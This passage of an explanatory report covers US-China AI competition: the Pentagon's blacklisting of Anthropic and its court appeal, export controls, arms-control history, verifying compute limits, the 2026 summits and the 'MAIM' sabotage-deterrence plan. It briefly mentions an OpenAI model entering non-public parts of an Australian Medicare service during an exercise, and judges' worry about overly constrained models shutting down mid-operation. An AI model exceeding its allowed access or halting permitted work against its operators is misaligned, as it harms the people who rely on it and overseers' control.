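The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. The majority held that a supplier can create a risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could not avoid that influence by keeping an old model forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

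Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The industry group CCIA also objected, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,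 expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured presidents.

### What the ban achieved

The government did not apply its ban consistently. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now, according to the New York Times story *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, because senior officials there argued they could not easily protect the Pentagon's systems without it.

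The military replaced Claude in most of its work. Michael told Vincent that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and Maven had moved months earlier. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the BBC learned in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had reason to make the change sound successful, but he also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake.

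The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because other companies sold models that did most of the same jobs about as well. It had much less power where Anthropic was clearly ahead, as the NSA's exception shows. If one company gained a long lead through recursive self-improvement, threatening to stop buying from it would probably achieve little.

Lin found that the ban had discouraged public debate about AI. The ban may also discourage some companies from selling to the military, because a company that never supplies it cannot lose its other government customers in a dispute over terms. A government could reduce this risk by stating its conditions before it signs, and by simply ending the contract if the two sides later disagree.

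### Controlling what companies release

A contract gives the government access only to what a company has agreed to sell. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before their release. The NSA could use that time to look for flaws in American networks before attackers have the same model.

The order itself requires no licence for new models, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system.

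Export controls can stop a release within hours, but they affect many people who are not the target. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The June restrictions shut out some of the people who invented Mythos. The restrictions also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which no government can withdraw.

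In early August, officials told the largest developers that the U.S. government would review new models for dangers including help with biological weapons and the ability to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive briefed on the policy told the New York Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption has some practical basis, since the government cannot make a company in Beijing submit a model, but it could still review open models from American companies.

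The U.S. government has not used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and it is unclear how far the law would reach. Ordering a factory to deliver tanks to the army first is simpler than ordering researchers to train a model that behaves differently. The researchers could resign, and officials might be unable to tell a sincere effort from a half-hearted one.

### A Manhattan Project for AI?

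In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much larger role for the government. Its first recommendation was a programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The government would mostly pay private companies rather than replace them. It would sign long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the work top priority for supplies.

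The need for public money is the weakest reason for a government programme to build AGI. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and the four largest American technology companies planned to invest almost 20 times that adjusted amount in 2026 alone. Companies are already racing to build AGI because they expect to sell it, whereas no private customer wanted to pay for enriched uranium in 1942.

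The better arguments for a national project are about control and secrecy. It could combine the compute of several companies, guard its models against foreign spies and give the armed forces first use. But it would lose some of the benefits of competition, since several companies trying different methods are less likely to all make the same mistake. Strict secrecy would also exclude many of the foreign-born researchers that American laboratories depend on.

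The proposal could also start the race with China that it was meant to win. The commission offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme, and an official American project would give Beijing a strong reason to start one. Congress has not created the proposed American programme. In November 2025 Trump ordered a smaller effort, the Genesis Mission, to connect government laboratories' computers and data for AI research. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project too, but its stated aim is scientific discovery.

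### Would lighter regulation help?

Another way to strengthen private AI is to regulate it less. Supporters argue that safety rules take up engineers' time, delay products and favour large companies that can afford lawyers. Differing state laws make this worse, because a developer may have to meet several sets of requirements for one model. Supporters also argue that if China is only months behind, the United States could lose its lead through even a short delay. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it.

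In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes politicians and companies that promote it. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Companies that would have to follow the rules have an obvious interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong.

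Abiri argues that deregulation would make the country safer only if it produced a lasting lead, sped up innovation, and brought security benefits greater than the new risks. He thinks it does none of these.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Chinese models have stayed close since then, which supports his argument. But countries whose models perform similarly on a test can still differ greatly in how many copies they can run. Abiri also assumes that rivals will keep catching up, and recursive self-improvement could change that. A supporter of deregulation who expected it soon could reasonably value even two extra months.

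Abiri's evidence on innovation is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. But both companies also received large subsidies, and setting a target for clean cars is different from requiring tests before an AI model's release. Research on environmental regulation generally finds only small effects on competitiveness. This suggests sensible rules need not be very expensive, but it doesn't show that they speed companies up.

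His strongest point is his third, that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an American company builds it. If a developer doesn't test whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, terrorists can use the model against Americans, and if it protects the model badly, China can steal it. Some rules therefore protect a country's lead directly. Requiring developers to secure a model's parameters costs money, but it makes the model harder for a rival to copy.

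The Trump administration seems to have accepted part of this. It began with a hands-off policy, but by August 2026 it was reviewing new models itself. But when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some officials responded, "What about China?" China also regulates AI. Since 2023, its developers have had to register public chatbots with the government and show that the chatbots' answers follow censorship rules, yet they have stayed close to the frontier.

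The case for lighter rules is strongest where existing rules slow construction or adoption without making anyone safer. Faster permits for power lines would help American companies use more chips, and simpler software approvals might have given Vincent's official better tools at work. The government could make both changes and still test dangerous models.

### Military-civil fusion

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and two years later took charge of a new commission to direct it. The policy covers shared laboratories, common technical standards, state investment funds and exchanges of researchers. Chinese officials have used the name less since about 2020, by which time American sanctions were targeting the policy, but they have kept most of it in place.

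China's armed forces publish many of their less secret requirements online, and private firms can bid on them. Some universities have close ties to the defence industry and work with companies on joint projects. State funds own shares in many AI developers. A 2017 law requires all organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a company that refused a request could not count on the courts to protect it.

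The Chinese military can also use a product without the maker's help. In May 2024, state television showed soldiers exercising in Cambodia with a robot dog that carried a rifle. The robot closely resembled a model from Unitree, which said it did not sell to the military. Open-weight models make this easier, because once a unit has downloaded a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek cannot impose terms as Anthropic tried to do. The American military could avoid suppliers' limits in the same way, but the best American open-weight model is about six months behind the leaders.

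CSET researchers examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024 to more than 1,500 organizations. State-owned arms groups and their research institutes were among the largest winners. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies with no declared state ownership, most of them founded since 2010. A subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, was one of the most successful.

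These figures show that private companies do a real share of China's military AI work. The figures probably overstate that share, because the most secret contracts are not public and are more likely to go to state-owned groups. More than three-quarters of the winners received only one contract, so many may have no lasting relationship with the armed forces.

Corruption has damaged China's weapons-buying system at the top. Li Shangfu ran the department that buys the country's weapons from 2017 to 2022, then became defence minister. In July 2023 his old department publicly asked for reports of corrupt purchases going back to October 2017, soon after he took charge. He lost his post as minister in October 2023, and the Communist Party expelled him the next year for taking and giving bribes. In January 2026 the government announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general,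 who had run weapons purchasing before Li.

While the purges last, an official who fears an investigation has good reason to buy from a large state-owned group, even if a young company offers better software. If the software fails, the official can at least say the supplier was a safe choice.

Private companies also need security clearances, and often special licences, before they can do sensitive work, and the state-owned groups they compete with may control the subcontracts. They can also lose foreign business by taking military work. Several large developers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and a company that rents American chips abroad risks losing access to them if it works openly for the armed forces.

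American start-ups have complained about many of the same things, but they can go to court, which is not a realistic option for a Chinese start-up shut out by a state-owned arms group. Palantir sued the US Army in 2016 because the army planned to have a new intelligence system built without properly considering commercial software. Palantir won, and in 2019 the army chose it to supply part of that system.

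## Can the two powers limit the race?

The United States uses chip controls and military contracts to stay ahead of China. The two governments could also agree to limit what they build or how they use it. So far they have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, hold talks about AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, but neither has let the other check anything.

### What made Cold War limits possible

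During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. Before they answered, a second message arrived with tougher terms. Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he would remove the missiles, partly because a broadcast was faster than a telegram.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones, because officials thought written messages were harder to misunderstand. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship Liberty. American aircraft flew towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. The hotline let one side explain a movement that the other could see and might misread, but it did not limit any weapon.

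Limits on weapons depended on what each side could observe. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the three countries left underground tests out of the ban because Moscow would not accept as many inspections as Washington wanted.

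In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would use its own satellites to count the other's launchers, and both promised not to hide their launchers. Counting by satellite was practical because a missile silo takes months to build and cannot move.

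But the satellites could count silos, not the warheads inside the missiles. Both countries began putting several warheads on each missile, and the American total more than doubled during the 1970s.

The best-known breach of the ABM Treaty shows how slowly enforcement worked. In 1983 American satellites photographed a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outwards. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the breach only in 1989. One radar could not change the balance of power in six years, but a delay that long could matter more in AI, which has advanced quickly since ChatGPT was released less than six years ago.

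### Which parts of AI can inspectors check?

AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same model and disagree about whether it had changed the balance of power.

Data centres and chips are the easiest parts of AI development to observe. Large data centres use a lot of power and give off heat, and only a few companies can make the best chips. How much this helps depends on the size of the project a treaty is meant to stop.

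California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip that managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 2.9 million days to reach that threshold, so 29,000 chips could do it in 100 days. They would need roughly 45 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre. A training run 100 times larger would need 2.9 million chips to finish in the same time, about two and a half times Colossus 2's capacity in H100-equivalents. Satellites could probably find a site that big, or a group of linked sites, but they could easily miss a 45-megawatt one.

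Better training methods would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁸ calculations to train today would take fewer than 4 × 10²⁶ in three years. The limit would have to keep falling to prevent developers from reaching the same ability.

Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside a building are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan air strikes. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would regularly save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips. The developer would explain how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would repeat some of the calculations to see whether the explanation was true.

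Such a sample can be small. If 1 percent of the chips at a site are used for forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. Smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of chips to China, so the inspectors would start with an incomplete list.

Inspections could also help spies. An inspector with access to a model's parameters might copy them, whereas counting missile silos does not teach an inspector how to build a better missile. Each government already accuses the other of espionage, so both would probably resist inspections of the models themselves.

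AI might eventually make compliance easier to check. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements, and software can already search satellite pictures much faster than people can. AI would be less help in finding a model stored on an unmarked hard drive.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It covers only the final decision, so software could still warn of an attack, recommend a response or choose targets. The commitment has no procedure for checking compliance.

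Trump and Xi revived official talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have a reason to attend but disclose little.

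Xi's visit to Washington in September produced more. The White House said the countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which have nearly the same wording. But the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

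Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh among the summit's outcomes. According to the same text, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The incident channel is the most practical of these promises. However, as of 17 November, the two governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

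One government could easily mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese government network instead, Beijing might have suspected American intelligence. A prompt warning from Washington would help only if Chinese officials believed it, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same warning.

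A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The balloon case supports them, because the two countries already had a defence hotline and it did not help.

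Chinese negotiators left the details for November because they were short of time in September, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account expected the next session to cover which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how quickly each side must report it, and what should happen if one side fails to do so. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, by contrast, that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

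The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November settled none of these details in public. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military AI. According to the Reuters report on AsiaOne, he first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then spoke of "major military actions". The first wording would bar a warship's guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the second would allow this and let many other weapons fire automatically too.

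The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent said, but much less specific. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

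There is no sign of a published result from a separate November session of the dialogue either. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Date | Promise | What it commits the governments to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise, without inspections |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue | Talks |
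| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Setting one up, with no public rules for its use |
| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communication | Reaching an agreement later |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Unclear, because only the American side has described it |

None of these is a treaty, so none binds either country as the 1972 agreements did, but they may still be useful. The September summit made no major breakthrough, and relations now depend a great deal on the two leaders getting along. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that regular contacts between officials could make relations more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

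### Human control over weapons

The two governments could turn the vague Shenzhen understanding into specific rules. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps both governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The uses covered by the rules would determine what counts as cheating.

For nuclear weapons, cheating would mean letting a computer order a launch. The other country would probably not notice until it was too late. But leaders have little reason to cheat, since few would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think a weaker state that is losing ground might be an exception. They also cite the argument that, during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, software built on the assumption that its opponent was perfectly rational might have made mistakes that American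 and Soviet officials avoided.

The 2024 promise is therefore likely to hold, mainly because it requires little of either country. A ban on hacking the other side's nuclear command networks would require more. The victim of a breach might find the intruder but would have trouble proving who was responsible, or whether the hacker meant to spy or to disable the network. Its safest response would be to disconnect the affected computers and call the other side on the military crisis line, though the call might go unanswered.

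Rules for ordinary weapons are harder to write. In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, China listed the characteristics of the autonomous weapons that concerned it, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. On a strict reading, a drone that chooses and attacks people by itself would be acceptable as long as it had an off switch. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders wide discretion to decide what is appropriate.

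Even a precise rule would be difficult to enforce, because the difference between a drone that needs human approval to attack and one that does not may be a single software setting, which an operator could change after an inspection. An army could also technically comply by having an exhausted officer approve hundreds of targets a day. If one side suspected cheating, its natural response would be to automate its own weapons, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

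Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to check. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop dangerous manoeuvres such as pretending to attack each other's ships. Captains could see a breach for themselves, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. China and the United States could similarly agree to mark their uncrewed ships and aircraft clearly, or to keep them a set distance from each other's crewed ones. Such an agreement could prevent some of the encounters that might start a crisis, though it would not stop an army from automating its headquarters.

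### Slowing frontier development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development. He warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company was slowing down too and that competitive pressure on American companies did not justify recklessness. If Amodei is right about China, American developers can slow down only as far as their lead allows, and a longer pause requires slowing China too.

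That lead is only about three months in models, so an American pause of the same length could erase it if Chinese developers kept up their pace. They might slow down, because they learn a good deal from American models. American laboratories would also have stronger unreleased models and far more compute. Amodei's argument is therefore weak against a pause of a few weeks and much stronger against one of a year.

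Outsiders already struggle to tell how much the American companies have slowed down. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest model on sale in early December, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have released a better one if it had not slowed down. Chinese and American officials would have the same problem checking each other's promises to pause.

A treaty would need a clearer limit, and each obvious choice favours one side:

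- A cap on the size of training runs would cost the United States more, because China has too few chips for the largest runs anyway.
- A freeze on the total number of AI chips would preserve an American advantage in compute that is already about six to one. The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on missile launchers in 1972, after it had caught up.

A cap might appeal to Chinese leaders, since they talk more about using AI than about building the most powerful model. American leaders would accept one only if they believed that an uncontrolled race was more dangerous than losing part of their country's advantage.

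To cheat on a cap, a country would have to run a secret project or split a large one among many sites. Satellites might spot new buildings and power lines, chipmakers' records might show missing chips, and employees might talk. Journalists, investors and courts scrutinize American companies, so China would probably find it easier to detect American cheating than the United States would to detect Chinese cheating.

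The obvious penalty for breaking the cap is that the other country resumes its own work. This threat is believable because it is easy to carry out and does not start a war. It would work well if AI progressed steadily and the cheater gained only a few months. But if the secret project had already produced a model that could rapidly improve itself, the other country might resume too late to catch up.

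For now, politics makes such a treaty unlikely. In September Trump played down the need for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the summit also left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition.

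A smaller step would be to agree on what developers must do before they release a system. In a November commentary for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri, the critic of deregulation, suggested this as the next subject for the dialogue (Abiri, 2026). Both governments already check some models before release, so they would be comparing existing rules instead of creating an institution.

They could also check some of the results themselves. American experts can download a Chinese open-weight model and see whether it helps with biological weapons, and Chinese experts can test an American model that is on sale. If a model failed, the other government could publish the evidence or ban the product. But an open-weight model would already be on thousands of computers by then, and outside tests would not cover a model that a laboratory kept for its own research.

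### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a plan that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. If both sides understood this, neither would gain from an all-out attempt to build one.

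Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described an arrangement in which governments could sabotage each other's AI projects. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A government would begin by spying on a rival's laboratory. It could then secretly damage a training run, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the site. They wanted governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

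The plan accounts for how frightened a government might be of losing and does not rely on trust. It could also make a treaty more attractive, because a country that expected sabotage might prefer inspections.

The main weakness of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that nobody has defined the forbidden act. A training run could produce a better chatbot or a system that makes its owner unbeatable, and even the developer may not know in advance which it will get. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an attack it can hardly miss, but under MAIM it has to rely on intelligence reports and act before the danger appears.

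Intelligence about a rival's AI program can be unreliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that China is making an all-out attempt at superintelligence. Suppose also that American intelligence detects 80 percent of real attempts but raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. It would then raise a correct alarm in 4 percent of all years and a false one in 9.5 percent, so about 70 percent of alarms would be wrong. Acting on any alarm could start a conflict with a nuclear power.

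Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have answered such criticism by arguing that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits. The Cold War partly supports them, because neither superpower knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But both could wait in a crisis, whereas a government that thought its rival was weeks from an unbeatable AI would feel it had to act immediately.

Sabotage might also fail. The Stuxnet computer virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. A large AI company can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, often within hours. The RAND researcher cited earlier doubted that either country could destroy the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons. Three other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl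 Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned whether the plan would produce a stable balance.

The threat of sabotage is also hard to make believable. A country can test a nuclear missile publicly without making the missile less dangerous, but if it proves that it can break into a rival's data centre, the rival will look for the flaw and fix it. If it keeps the method secret, the rival may not believe the threat until the attack has happened. Once both countries expect sabotage, engineers who find a ruined training run will also have to consider whether a foreign government did it, even when the cause is a faulty cable.
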